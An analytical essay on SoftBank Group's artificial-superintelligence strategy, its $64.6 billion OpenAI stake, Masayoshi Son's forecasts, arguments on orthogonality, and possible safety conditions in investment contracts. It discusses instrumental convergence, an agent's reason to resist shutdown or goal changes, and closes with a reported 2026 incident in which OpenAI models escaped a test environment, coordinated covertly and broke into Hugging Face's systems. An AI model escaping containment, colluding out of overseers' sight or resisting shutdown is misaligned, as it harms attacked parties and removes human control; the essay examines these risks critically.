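# SoftBank's artificial superintelligence strategy and its AI governance

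## SoftBank's companies and its stake in OpenAI

SoftBank Group Corp. is a Japanese holding company that mainly owns stakes in other companies. It began in 1981 as a software wholesaler, moved into the internet, broadband and mobile phones as each became central to the industry, and now invests mostly in artificial intelligence. Its founder, Masayoshi Son, is still chairman and chief executive. *Toward the ASI Era*, a chapter of SoftBank Group's 2025 annual report, describes the company's mission as realising artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, "for the evolution of humanity".

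SoftBank Group is counting on OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, to achieve superintelligence. It has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI for a stake of about 13%, calls it its most important partner, and believes it is closer than any other company to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI roughly as capable as a person. But the stake does not let SoftBank Group run OpenAI. SoftBank Group has made superintelligence its purpose and is paying another company to build it, which raises the question of what, if anything, it asks OpenAI about safety.

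OpenAI is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Frontier risk is the chance of very large harm from such models. Some of that risk is misuse, where a person uses a model to do something they otherwise couldn't, such as designing a dangerous pathogen or breaking into a power grid. The rest is loss of control, where an AI system acts against the intentions of the people operating it and they cannot correct it or shut it down. These dangers have little in common with the everyday problems of AI in business, such as a chatbot that leaks customers' details or a hiring tool that disfavours women, so a company can have careful rules on privacy and bias but none on frontier risk.

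### Who owns whom

The several companies that carry the SoftBank name or belong to its group do different things. The voting shares in this table are as of 31 March 2026 and come from SoftBank Group's *ソフトバンクグループレポート 2026* (2026), its annual report in Japanese. The entry for SB Intuitions comes from that company's *Company Information*.

| Company | Owner | Role |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank Group Corp. | Its own shareholders; Son leads it | Invests, and holds the stakes in the companies below |
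| Vision Fund 2 | SoftBank Group, through a wholly owned manager | Invests; holds the OpenAI shares |
| SoftBank Corp. | SoftBank Group, 40.1% of votes | Runs a Japanese phone and broadband business; sells AI services |
| SB Intuitions | SoftBank Corp., 100% | Makes Japanese-language AI models |
| LY Corporation | SoftBank Corp.'s part of the group, 62.4% of votes | Runs Yahoo! JAPAN and the messaging app LINE |
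| Arm | SoftBank Group, 86.7% of votes | Designs processors |
| SB Energy | SoftBank Group, 100% | Builds solar plants and data centres |

SoftBank Group, the parent company that finances OpenAI, is easily confused with SoftBank Corp., the phone company. SoftBank Group counts SoftBank Corp. as a subsidiary, although outside shareholders hold most of the phone company's votes. The group says its main subsidiaries run autonomously under their own chief executives. A rule that SoftBank Corp. adopts for its own use of AI therefore does not automatically bind SoftBank Group.

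Most of the group's own work on AI models happens on SoftBank Corp.'s side. SB Intuitions, founded in March 2023, develops large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) specialised for Japanese. Its director of research, Yoshihisa Ijiri, also leads work at LY Corporation on AI that handles images and sound. Neither company is a frontier lab. SoftBank Corp. also helps sell OpenAI's technology through SB OAI Japan, a joint venture with SoftBank Group and OpenAI that launched on 5 November 2025 (SoftBank Corp., 2025). The venture markets a package of OpenAI's products and installation services to businesses, called "Crystal intelligence".

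Arm and SB Energy supply infrastructure for AI. Arm licenses its processor designs to companies that build them into phones, computers and cars, and it collects a royalty on the chips they sell. In March 2026 it added a chip of its own, the Arm AGI CPU. SoftBank Group also owns two smaller chip designers outright, Ampere and Graphcore. SB Energy (formally Energy Global, the name used in the annual report) is constructing a data-centre building in Texas in partnership with OpenAI, as part of the Stargate programme. SB Energy plans to list its shares, and the chipmaker Nvidia has pledged to invest $3 billion in it, according to 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report.

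Vision Fund 2 formally owns the OpenAI shares. SB Global Advisers, a wholly owned subsidiary of SoftBank Group, manages the fund, and SoftBank Group invests in it as a limited partner. Limited partners normally leave the running of a fund to its manager, but SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) records that its own board approved the latest $30 billion on 20 February 2026 and left the final terms to the chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto. If anyone at SoftBank attached a safety condition to that money, it was probably Goto or the board.

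MASA USA LLC, a company that Son controls, holds 17.25% of the equity in a co-investment programme attached to the fund. SoftBank Group's note on the programme does not list the investments in it, so the figure does not establish that Son personally owns part of the OpenAI stake.

### The payments

SoftBank Group first invested in OpenAI in September 2024 and had put in $2.2 billion by the end of March 2025. On 31 March it signed an agreement to invest up to $40 billion, but planned from the start to have other investors provide $10 billion of it, according to SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). Those co-investors eventually contributed $11 billion and SoftBank Group $30 billion. SoftBank Group paid $7.5 billion in April 2025 and $22.5 billion on 26 December, which brought its ownership to about 11%, according to its *Completion of Additional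 $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

SoftBank had already reported that percentage before December. On a results call held before the $22.5 billion payment, an analyst asked whether the 11% in the company's slides included the effect of that payment, and SoftBank Group's chief financial officer confirmed that it did.

OpenAI changed its legal form between the two payments, and the larger payment depended in part on that change. The 2025 agreement was with OpenAI Global, LLC, the lab's for-profit subsidiary, and its affiliates. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalisation, and Vision Fund 2 became a shareholder in a new company, OpenAI Group PBC (SoftBank Group, 2026). A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

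The 2026 agreement added $30 billion in three equal parts. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) confirms that the first was paid on 1 April, and SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) confirms that the second was paid on 1 July. SoftBank paid the third on 1 October, according to its results of 10 November, which the Chinese business press summarised in 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). The results also put its total investment in OpenAI at $54.6 billion at the end of September, a figure that appears in 观点新媒体's *软银第二财季亏损1.12万亿日元 对OpenAI累计投资646亿美元* (2026).

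| Date | Payment | Sum of the payments in this table | SoftBank Group's own running total | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to March 2025 | $2.2bn | $2.2bn | | |
| April 2025 | $7.5bn | $9.7bn | | |
| 26 December 2025 | $22.5bn | $32.2bn | $34.6bn (February 2026) | about 11% |
| 1 April 2026 | $10bn | $42.2bn | | |
| 1 July 2026 | $10bn | $52.2bn | $54.6bn (end of September) | |
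| 1 October 2026 | $10bn | $62.2bn | $64.6bn | about 13% |

The two sets of totals differ by $2.4 billion. All of it predates the 2026 payments, since SoftBank Group put its investment at $34.6 billion before it made them and each later total adds only the new money. If $2.2 billion is a full count for the year to March 2025, SoftBank invested the missing amount during the following eleven months. The announcements of the individual payments do not explain it. Purchases of existing shares, for instance from OpenAI's employees, could account for the difference, but that is a guess. The $64.6 billion figure is safer because it is the company's own cumulative count.

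SoftBank Group's $30 billion investment in 2025 bought about 11% of OpenAI's shares, but another $30 billion in 2026 added only about two percentage points because OpenAI had become much more expensive. The parties valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the 2026 round, which made SoftBank Group's existing 11% worth about $80 billion. If SoftBank Group had been the only investor in that round, its stake would have been worth about $110 billion, or roughly 14.5% of a company valued at $760 billion. New shares issued to other investors would explain why the stake was only 13%.

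SoftBank's stake in OpenAI may have changed again since 1 October, the date of the totals of $64.6 billion and about 13%. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported on 7 November 2026 that SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX were among the participants in a new round, according to two investors. OpenAI had by then raised $11 billion of the up to $30 billion it was seeking. The investors did not give SoftBank's share, and three days later Goto declined to discuss the round.

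### What the stake is worth to SoftBank Group

SoftBank Group bought preferred shares with its 2026 payments. Preferred shareholders are usually paid before common shareholders when a company distributes money, for example after a sale or liquidation, and they can negotiate extra rights. SoftBank Group's preferred shares will convert automatically into common shares if OpenAI lists on a stock exchange. Rights attached only to the preferred shares would normally end at that point, so a safety condition written into them might last only until the listing.

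SoftBank Group judges its own success by net asset value, which SoftBank Group's *NAV（Net Asset Value）とLTV（Loan to Value）* (2026) describes as the most important measure of what the group is worth. The formula is short:

net asset value = value of the shares it holds − adjusted net debt

SoftBank Group's stated aim is to maximize its net asset value over the medium to long term. Net asset value is the value of a company's holdings minus its net debt, so a company with holdings of $100 billion and net debt of $20 billion has a net asset value of $80 billion. If the holdings lose 10% of their value and the debt doesn't change, net asset value falls by 12.5%, to $70 billion.

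Arm, which SoftBank Group bought in 2016, is a large part of its holdings, and OpenAI is now another very large one. At the November valuation of $1.25 trillion, 13% of OpenAI would be worth about $160 billion, roughly two and a half times what SoftBank Group paid. Every 10% change in OpenAI's valuation would move the value of the holdings by around $16 billion. These changes also affect reported profit, because SoftBank Group revalues the OpenAI shares each quarter and books the change as a gain or loss. It does not book changes in Arm's share price this way, because Arm is a subsidiary. 凤凰网 noted that a rise in the value of the OpenAI shares helped SoftBank Group earn a net profit of ¥2.5 trillion in the three months to September 2025.

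SoftBank Group still has a reason to care about safety, since a disaster at OpenAI would presumably destroy much of the stake's value. But its net asset value reflects frontier risk only to the extent that other investors have already priced it in, and in the meantime whatever raises OpenAI's valuation also raises SoftBank's net asset value.

### The public record

Evidence about what SoftBank Group asks of OpenAI comes from the group's press releases, annual reports, results calls and stock-exchange filings, and from Son's speeches. Some of these documents repeat others, so counting them overstates the amount of evidence. On 1 July 2026, for example, SoftBank Group filed the text of that day's press release with the Singapore Exchange under the same title.

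The press releases also summarise the investment contracts without reproducing them. The release on the 2026 agreement gives the amounts, dates, valuation and type of share. According to the release, the investment is subject to "customary closing conditions", which it does not list. SoftBank Group announced no safety condition in the release, but the contract may still contain one, because a two-page summary could easily omit, for example, a clause giving an investor access to safety test results.

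The annual report's chapter on risk is more informative, since a listed company has good reason to disclose there whatever might hurt its shareholders. It has a separate entry on the OpenAI investment, written as of June 2026. SoftBank Group warns that, as a minority shareholder, it has limited influence over OpenAI's strategy and decisions, and that OpenAI's managers may not adopt the course it thinks best. It adds that OpenAI might put its public-benefit mission ahead of shareholder value, against SoftBank Group's interests as an investor. This warning is in tension with the 2025 report, in which SoftBank Group claimed to share that mission, but the two are compatible because a company can believe in a purpose and still owe its shareholders a warning about the financial risk. In this entry, SoftBank Group discusses the mission that OpenAI's safety commitments are supposed to serve only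 as a financial risk.

The entry's other risks are commercial or legal: OpenAI might lose talented staff, attract too few users, earn less revenue than expected, be burdened by long-term contracts for chips and computing power, or lose lawsuits. The entry does not list misuse of the models or loss of control. SoftBank Group offers these risks as examples, so it may have considered frontier risks too, but the omission suggests that they were not prominent when it explained to investors what could go wrong with its largest AI investment. In *Message from Our Chief Risk Officer (CRO)*, Ichimura (2026) similarly calls AI an investment area "with a high degree of uncertainty" and cites the rapid pace of innovation.

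SoftBank Group says that after investing in OpenAI, it monitors financial and management information, key performance measures, and the gap between the original business plan and actual progress. For its investments in general, it first examines a company's technology, business model, competitors, finances, legal compliance and governance, along with the character and ability of influential founders. After investing, it monitors governance and sometimes sends directors or advises management. Governance is the only item listed that would naturally include frontier risk, and SoftBank Group does not specify what it covers.

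## What SoftBank means by artificial superintelligence

To ask OpenAI for safe superintelligence, SoftBank Group must know what it means by the term. Its definition comes from Son, who has been explaining it to shareholders since 2023 and has changed it several times.

At the June 2023 shareholder meeting, Son showed slides about the "Birth of Superhuman", as Fortune (2023) reported. That October, he still expected AGI to be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity combined, according to Reuters (2023). By June 2024, he expected less of AGI and applied the superhuman forecast to ASI instead. In *CEO Message*, his letter in that year's annual report, Son (2024) described AGI as no greater than a human genius. He expected ASI to emerge when many AGI models formed a network and caused one another to evolve, and to be ten thousand times more intelligent than people.

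Son has often attached dates to these ideas. For the June 2024 meeting, the table below uses Newsio's *SoftBank CEO says AI that is 10,000 times smarter than humans will* (2024), a repost of a CNBC report. WBUR (2025) broadcast his remarks at the White House launch of Stargate. The two entries for June 2026 are less reliable, because Stocktwits reports a CNBC interview second-hand and Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) condenses a long meeting into a page.

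| Date | AGI | ASI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Within 10 years | | Reuters |
| June 2024 | In 3 to 5 years | In 10 years | Newsio |
| January 2025 | "Very, very soon" | After AGI | WBUR |
| June 2026, interview | | In about 2 years | Stocktwits |
| June 2026, shareholder meeting | | In the next decade | Quartr |

Son's ten-year forecast from June 2024 would have left eight years by June 2026. At the shareholder meeting he seems to have still put ASI ten years away, but in the interview he reportedly said two. Son (2026), in *CEO Message*, wrote that he means to bring ASI to life in his seventies, which run from 2027 to 2037, so his personal plan fits either date. The difference matters for safety because a testing method that takes five years to develop would be ready for a superintelligence in 2036 but too late for one in 2028.

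### What the factor of 10,000 could measure

Son describes ASI as "ten thousand times smarter" but has been imprecise about the unit and the baseline. Newsio reports that he compared ASI with any human genius. AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026) reports that he compared it with a human at the 2026 shareholder meeting. In the AI News (2024) account of the 2024 meeting, a genius may be up to ten times as capable as an average person, so using a genius as the baseline would put ASI at up to 100,000 times the average. In his 2025 letter, SoftBank's *It all began with a photo*, Son dropped the number and required only that ASI surpass the human brain.

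In October 2023 he predicted AGI ten times smarter than all of humanity. If intelligence adds up across people, that is about 80 billion times one person's intelligence, so this AGI would be 8 million times smarter than the ASI he predicted in 2024. He surely didn't mean that. He seems to use the numbers to convey how big a change he expects, and he hasn't derived them from any measurement.

IQ can't be the missing unit, because it only ranks people against the rest of the population. Someone with a score of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with 70. Speed could be the unit, in which case a machine 10,000 times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in 53 minutes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same factor in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he imagined a simulated human brain on fast hardware that could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.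 Another possible unit is the number of minds, since 10,000 good scientists who never sleep and share everything they learn would be close to Son's picture of linked AGI models. Bostrom distinguishes both of these from a mind that thinks better. A faster mind can still be incapable of learning some things, as a goldfish would be of learning algebra.

Son probably has hardware in mind. When he met South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, in Seoul on 5 December 2025, he put the difference between a human brain and a goldfish's at 10,000 times, as RTÉ's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* reported. He said the coming gap between AI and people would come from hardware, not training or experience, according to Financial News' *Masayoshi Son* (2025). His ratio roughly matches neuron counts. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and biologists' estimates for small fish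 are near a ten-thousandth of that, or 8.6 million. But neuron count is a poor guide to intelligence, since an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person.

Computing power is no better as a yardstick. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, measured how a language model's error in predicting text falls as developers use more compute to train it:

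error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

With 10,000 times the compute, the error falls by a factor of 10,000^0.05, or about 1.6. So 10,000 times the hardware doesn't produce 10,000 times the intelligence in any obvious sense, though a small drop in error can bring a large gain in ability.

Bostrom defines superintelligence, without giving a number, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that far outplays people only at chess therefore doesn't qualify. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This standard is lower than superintelligence and easier to check, because a tester can give the system real jobs and compare its results with those of people.

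Son told shareholders in 2024 that AGI would not require people to change how they live. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's definition of AGI, since a machine that outperformed people at most paid work would disrupt employment even if it were no smarter than a gifted person. Frontier AI could also pose serious risks before ASI, because a model as good as a capable virologist could help someone make a pathogen. A contract that required precautions once AI became 10,000 times smarter than people would be impossible to enforce, and the precautions would come too late.

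### The four areas and the platform

Son wants SoftBank Group to become the "No. 1 ASI Platform Provider". At the June 2025 shareholder meeting, he gave himself ten years to do it and compared the goal with the positions of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank aims to become top 'artificial super intelligence' platform provider*. He also spoke of becoming the "organiser of the industry". A platform here is something other businesses have to build on or sell through. Its owner earns money from their work and can set terms for them, as Apple does when it decides which apps to allow in its store.

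In his 2026 letter, Son divides the work of achieving ASI into four areas: models to supply the intelligence, chips to run them, data centres and power plants to house the chips and supply their electricity, and robots that let AI act in the physical world. SoftBank Group's position varies considerably across these areas.

| Area | What SoftBank Group has | How much it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Models | About 13% of OpenAI | Little; OpenAI's managers run the company |
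| Chips | Arm, Ampere and Graphcore | 86.7% of Arm's votes; all of the other two |
| Infrastructure | SB Energy; plans for 10 GW of data centres in Ohio and 5 GW in France | Much, as developer, though it works with partners |
| Robots | Stakes in more than 30 companies; a deal to buy ABB's robotics business | Varies by company; Son expected the ABB deal to close in late 2026 |

Son likens the areas to the four corners of the board in Othello, where players capture discs by trapping them between two of their own. A disc in a corner can't be trapped, so whoever takes a corner keeps it. "We will control the 4 corners of ASI", he told shareholders in June 2026, according to Constellation Research's *The world according to Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son*. The comparison doesn't fit OpenAI, because SoftBank Group can lose its favoured position there without selling a share, for instance if OpenAI buys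 its chips and computing power elsewhere. At the same meeting, Son described the relationship more modestly, as working with OpenAI to keep its models evolving.

The plan could still succeed commercially. A company that supplied the chips, electricity and robots for everyone's AI would have a platform even if it owned no lab, and OpenAI's rivals could be its customers. Son wants net asset value to rise from ¥74 trillion in June 2026 to ¥1 quadrillion in 2042, or nearly 18% a year for 16 years. But a superintelligence will get whatever character it has mainly from the people who train the model, so Son's promise that ASI will be wise is a promise about OpenAI's product.

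### The case for full speed

Son said little about safety in his 2024 letter. The only risk management he mentioned was financial, and he implied that ASI would change the world because it would not stay within human "norms and boundaries". By June 2026 he was writing that ASI "cannot just be high intelligence" but must be "guided by wisdom" and act in harmony with human reason and morality. He does not expect it to replace people, and calls it a tool, a colleague and a partner. SoftBank Group repeats all this in the *Message from Chairman & CEO* on its website.

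He explained how he expects to get there in an interview with Christine Anderson, host of a podcast by the investment firm Blackstone, that circulated in October 2026. The fullest written account is in Chinese, 华尔街见闻's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*. An English summary, nextbigwhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026), is less reliable because it appears to attribute to Son some remarks by Blackstone's chairman, Stephen Schwarzman, including that the change will come gradually.

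Anderson reminded Son that OpenAI itself thinks the industry has not solved monitoring and alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend) well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed. Son replied that he was not in favour of slowing down, because technical progress solves such problems. He said societies should make rules for AI as they did for cars, such as stopping at red lights and not driving drunk. People should also use technology to defend against cyberattacks and to stop agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) from misbehaving. He added that people should teach agents right from wrong, so that the agents are good-hearted as well as powerful.

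She also asked Son about his forecast of AI 10,000 times smarter than people. He answered that AI would certainly be 1,000 times smarter, however one defines it. The headline reported this as a forecast of 1,000 times, but he may only have been giving a figure he thought nobody could dispute.

A strong argument behind these remarks is that people are dying now of problems that a superintelligence might solve. Son lost his father to cancer, and he hopes that ASI will prevent such diseases and cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level. The World Health Organization estimates that road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year. If Son is right, each year of delay means over a million avoidable deaths on the roads alone. Defenders also need good AI to keep up with attackers who have it. A supporter of Son could add that if careful developers slow down, careless ones may take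 the lead.

The harm from delaying ASI is real, but it can be compared with the risk of building it sooner. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. On the generous assumption that ASI would end all death the moment it arrived, a one-year delay would mean 60 million more deaths. The delay would break even if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.75 percentage points (60 million ÷ 8 billion), counting only people alive today. If ASI prevented a tenth of deaths, a reduction of 0.075 points would be enough to break even. Even if ASI would do enormous good, Son's case against delay therefore requires that an extra year of safety work would barely reduce the danger, and he has given no reason to think so.

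Son's claim that progress helps with safety is better supported. Better models can find software flaws before criminals do, and researchers can't study how a powerful system behaves until something like it exists. But progress also creates the systems that need controlling. If developers go faster at everything, methods of control may stay just as far behind or fall further behind. It therefore matters which work goes faster, and Son is less cautious about this than the lab he is funding.

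The comparison with cars is weaker. Countries developed their traffic rules over decades by learning from crashes that each killed a few people. The United States passed its first national law on vehicle safety standards in 1966, 58 years after Ford introduced the Model T, whereas Son expects ASI within ten years at most. Traffic law also works because the police can catch bad drivers. Courts can likewise punish people who misuse AI, but this approach works poorly for a system far more intelligent than the people policing it.

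### Whether intelligence brings benevolence

Son's remaining premise is that agents will turn out good. On the podcast he said that people have to teach them what is wrong, which suggests that good behaviour takes work. But he also described future AIs that are happier when people are happier, and he grouped immoral acts with stupid ones as things a smarter agent would avoid. These remarks are closer to the belief that goodness comes with intelligence.

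Bostrom denied any such link in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, which helps an agent achieve its goals but doesn't determine them. His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could understand human morality perfectly, predict exactly how people would object to losing their farmland to paperclip factories, and still treat their objections as an obstacle to plan around.

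Bostrom added that very different goals would lead to some of the same behaviour. An agent can hardly achieve anything if someone switches it off, changes its goals or takes away its resources, so it has a reason to prevent all of these whether its goal is to make paperclips or to cure cancer. He called this instrumental convergence, and it explains how a system could be dangerous without any malice.

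Some philosophers expect morality to come with reason. Kant thought that a fully rational being would recognise moral duties and be moved by them, while Hume thought that reason only serves whatever desires a person already has. David Chalmers pointed out in *The Singularity* (2010) that if Kant was right, a more rational machine might also be more moral. Argument helped to persuade people that slavery was wrong, which gives this view some support. But the Kantian view requires both that there are moral truths a superintelligence could discover and that knowing them would make it care, and some people seem to know that cruelty is wrong and not mind. Bostrom answers that even if moral knowledge does move fully rational beings, someone could still build a superb planner that wasn't fully rational in that sense.

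Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a different objection in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022). They argue that people who worry about superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. These people assume that a machine could outwit humanity because it can think about anything, but that it would go on making paperclips because it can think only about how to achieve its goal. A machine with truly general intelligence could consider whether paperclips were worth making. This is a fair criticism of the paperclip story, but the machine would have to judge its goal by some standard, and nothing guarantees that the standard would be a human one.

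A practical reply is that today's models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then train them to behave well, so nobody should expect one to end up with a random goal. I think this is the best reason for optimism, and it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is about what is possible, not what is likely. But this argument depends on the training, so it supports Son's claim that people must teach agents to be good and gives no reason to expect that smarter agents will need less teaching.

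### Goldfish, pets and the wrong hands

Son has used goldfish to make two different points. *Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish* (Taylor, 2023) reported that in October 2023 he asked an audience whether they wanted to be goldfish, by which he meant people who refuse to use AI. In Seoul two years later, he applied the comparison to everyone, telling President Lee that "we will become fish" and that AI would become like humans. He then compared people to pets, whose owners try to make them happy and live in peace with them, and told Lee not to worry about ASI eating people, since it doesn't eat protein. Lee laughed and said he was now a bit concerned.

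The reassurance doesn't address the usual worry, that AI would compete with people for resources. People have driven many species extinct without eating them, by turning their habitat into farms and towns. The comparison with pets also conflicts with Son's 2026 letter, because a person can control a tool or argue with a colleague, but a goldfish has no control over how it is kept.

Son may have gone further in Seoul. He said that people should stop thinking they can manage, teach or control AI, according to MEXC's *Masayoshi Son warns that humans cannot manage or teach AI* (2025), which cites Lee's policy adviser, Kim Yong-beom. iTiger's *South Korean President Meets SoftBank CEO to Discuss AI Collaboration* gives a similar account. Both sources are weak and may rely on the same briefing. Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Chief Son Meets with S. Korean Pres. Lee* reported only that Son stressed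 the need to consider coexistence. If he did say that people can't teach AI, he contradicted what he told Blackstone's podcast, unless he thinks that people can teach today's agents but not ASI, in which case the teaching would have to succeed before ASI arrived.

Son sounded more worried in Kyoto on 4 October 2026 than he had in July. He said superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous", and that countries must build trust with one another to control the threat. *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous"* (Constantin, 2026) took the remarks from Bloomberg, which called them uncharacteristic. In July, Son had told executives in Tokyo that people who condemn AI are "spitting upward", according to Fortune (2026).

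"In the wrong hands" describes misuse. Its remedies include guarding the models against theft, checking who uses them, and making agreements between governments, so Son's call for trust between countries makes sense. But a well-meaning company could also lose control of a system that it failed to understand, and keeping that system away from criminals and hostile states wouldn't prevent this. Son's podcast remarks about misbehaving agents do touch on loss of control, but his remedy was to teach the agents better, and he didn't say what should happen if that failed.

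His own plans may make this problem worse. In July, he said that 100 trillion AI agents will be making and acting on their own decisions by 2040, according to The Next Web's *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040*. That is more than 10,000 agents for every person alive, far too many for people to supervise one by one.

### What "must be wise" commits SoftBank to

Son writes that ASI must be guided by wisdom, which could be a forecast or a definition. If it is a forecast, he needs a reason to expect wisdom, and intelligence alone doesn't provide one. If it is a definition, an unwise machine wouldn't count as ASI however clever it was. Faster chips and better models then wouldn't support his predicted dates for ASI, because they are evidence that clever machines are coming, not wise ones. A dangerous machine would also still be possible, even if it didn't meet SoftBank's definition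 of ASI.

The sentence reads most naturally as a wish for wise machines. To make it a design requirement, someone would have to specify how to test a model for wisdom, who runs the test, and what happens to a model that fails. Son's letter covers none of this. SoftBank Group also could not meet such a requirement by itself, because OpenAI trains the models. It would have to persuade OpenAI to accept the test or write it into a contract.

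The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

Son and the signatories both want superintelligence to be safe, but they disagree about who has to prove what, and when. Son would build it and solve the problems along the way, as countries did with cars. The signatories would treat it more like a new drug, which a company may not sell until it has shown regulators that the drug is safe and effective.

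The signatories' statement is only a few lines long and doesn't explain who would judge whether scientists agree, or how governments would detect a secret project. A prohibition that only some countries obeyed could let the others take the lead. And if Son is right about the benefits, a long wait for consensus would mean many deaths that superintelligence could have prevented. These are reasons to doubt that a ban would work, but they don't make a superintelligence built at full speed any more likely to be wise.

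## Safety conditions in an investment, and the terms of the OpenAI deals

A safety condition is a term in an investment contract that makes money, rights or infrastructure depend on how a lab manages frontier risk. Investors have long used similar terms to protect themselves against fraud, excessive debt and bad management, so lawyers drafting one for an AI lab would have many precedents to copy. The examples in this table are invented. Two mention a frontier safety framework, a published plan in which a lab names dangerous capabilities, tests for them and commits to a response if they appear.

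| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition for payment | The investor pays only if the lab has published a frontier safety framework |
| Staged payment tied to a test | The last instalment is due once outside testers have failed to get help with a pathogen from the newest model |
| Continuing promise | The lab must keep following its framework, and owes compensation if it stops |
| Right to information | The lab must tell the investor about any serious safety incident within three days |
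| Board or veto right | The investor's director can block the release of a model that failed a safety test |
| Right to sell | The lab must buy back the shares if it abandons its safety tests |

These forms of safety condition work at different times. A condition for payment stops working once the investor has paid, while paying in stages keeps some pressure on the lab until the last instalment. After that, the investor has only its continuing rights. A right to information changes nothing by itself, but an investor can hardly enforce a promise without knowing whether the lab has broken it.

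To judge whether an investment term is a safety condition, it helps to ask whether the investor's money or rights would change if the lab handled frontier risk badly. A general right to sell shares isn't a safety condition. A board seat isn't automatically one either, since the investor's director may use it to push for faster releases.

### The $20 billion condition of 2025

SoftBank Group's March 2025 agreement with OpenAI made up to $20 billion of its investment conditional on a change in how OpenAI distributes money. The first payment, due in April, was $10 billion. The second, due in December, was up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025 (or, in certain circumstances, early 2026), and $10 billion if it did not. A waterfall is the order in which a company pays those with claims on its money, and how much each gets. OpenAI's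 old waterfall capped investors' profits and gave everything above the caps to its nonprofit parent.

Half of the $40 billion therefore depended on a change in profit rights. SoftBank Group's share is harder to work out, because it planned to bring in co-investors for $10 billion. It paid $7.5 billion of the first payment, which implies that others supplied $2.5 billion. If OpenAI had failed to recapitalise, SoftBank Group could not have used co-investors' money to reduce its own second payment below $10 billion.

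| | If OpenAI recapitalised | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| First payment | $10bn | $10bn |
| Second payment | $30bn | $10bn |
| Total | $40bn | $20bn |
| SoftBank Group's own money | $30bn | $17.5bn |
| Co-investors' money | $10bn | $2.5bn |

So $12.5 billion of SoftBank Group's own money, 42% of its planned investment, depended on the condition. The right-hand column shows minimum amounts, since SoftBank Group's wording leaves open whether co-investors could have added more. OpenAI ultimately met the condition.

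The Decoder's *Softbank leads OpenAI's $40 billion funding round* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had to become a for-profit company. This is slightly imprecise, because SoftBank Group was already investing in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary and wanted different rights to the profits.

The extra $20 billion depended on whether OpenAI recapitalised, not on its safety record. The condition still shows that SoftBank Group could make a huge sum depend on how OpenAI organised itself. However, OpenAI had proposed a restructuring in December 2024, three months before the agreement, so SoftBank Group was paying for something OpenAI already wanted. A lab would probably resist much harder if a condition slowed down its releases.

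SoftBank Group also negotiated protection against a fall in OpenAI's value. Its 2025 investment would convert into preferred shares with a "1x liquidation preference", a first claim to the amount it had invested if OpenAI is sold or wound up. The preference compensates SoftBank whether the value falls because of a price war or a safety disaster, as long as there is something left to sell, but it does nothing to prevent harm to anyone else.

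### Three payments on three dates

The February 2026 agreement split another $30 billion into three installments, to be paid on scheduled dates. SoftBank Group named only one event that could change the later dates, a stock-market listing by OpenAI, which could have brought them forward. Son said that the money would "accelerate OpenAI's research and ecosystem expansion".

The "customary closing conditions" are probably those found in most deals, which require that each side's statements about itself are still true, that no court has forbidden the transaction and that regulators have given any necessary approval. Some contracts also let the buyer withdraw after a "material adverse change", meaning serious and lasting damage to the business. SoftBank Group might have been able to use such a clause after a catastrophe, but courts read these clauses narrowly, and a dangerous model that sold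 well would not trigger one.

Events in the summer of 2026 provide a rough test of whether the last payment depended on safety. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners critical of OpenAI's restructuring, compiled the details from OpenAI's technical report, outside investigations and the press. Around 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be separate had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. It called the incident a potential "warning shot" for loss of control.

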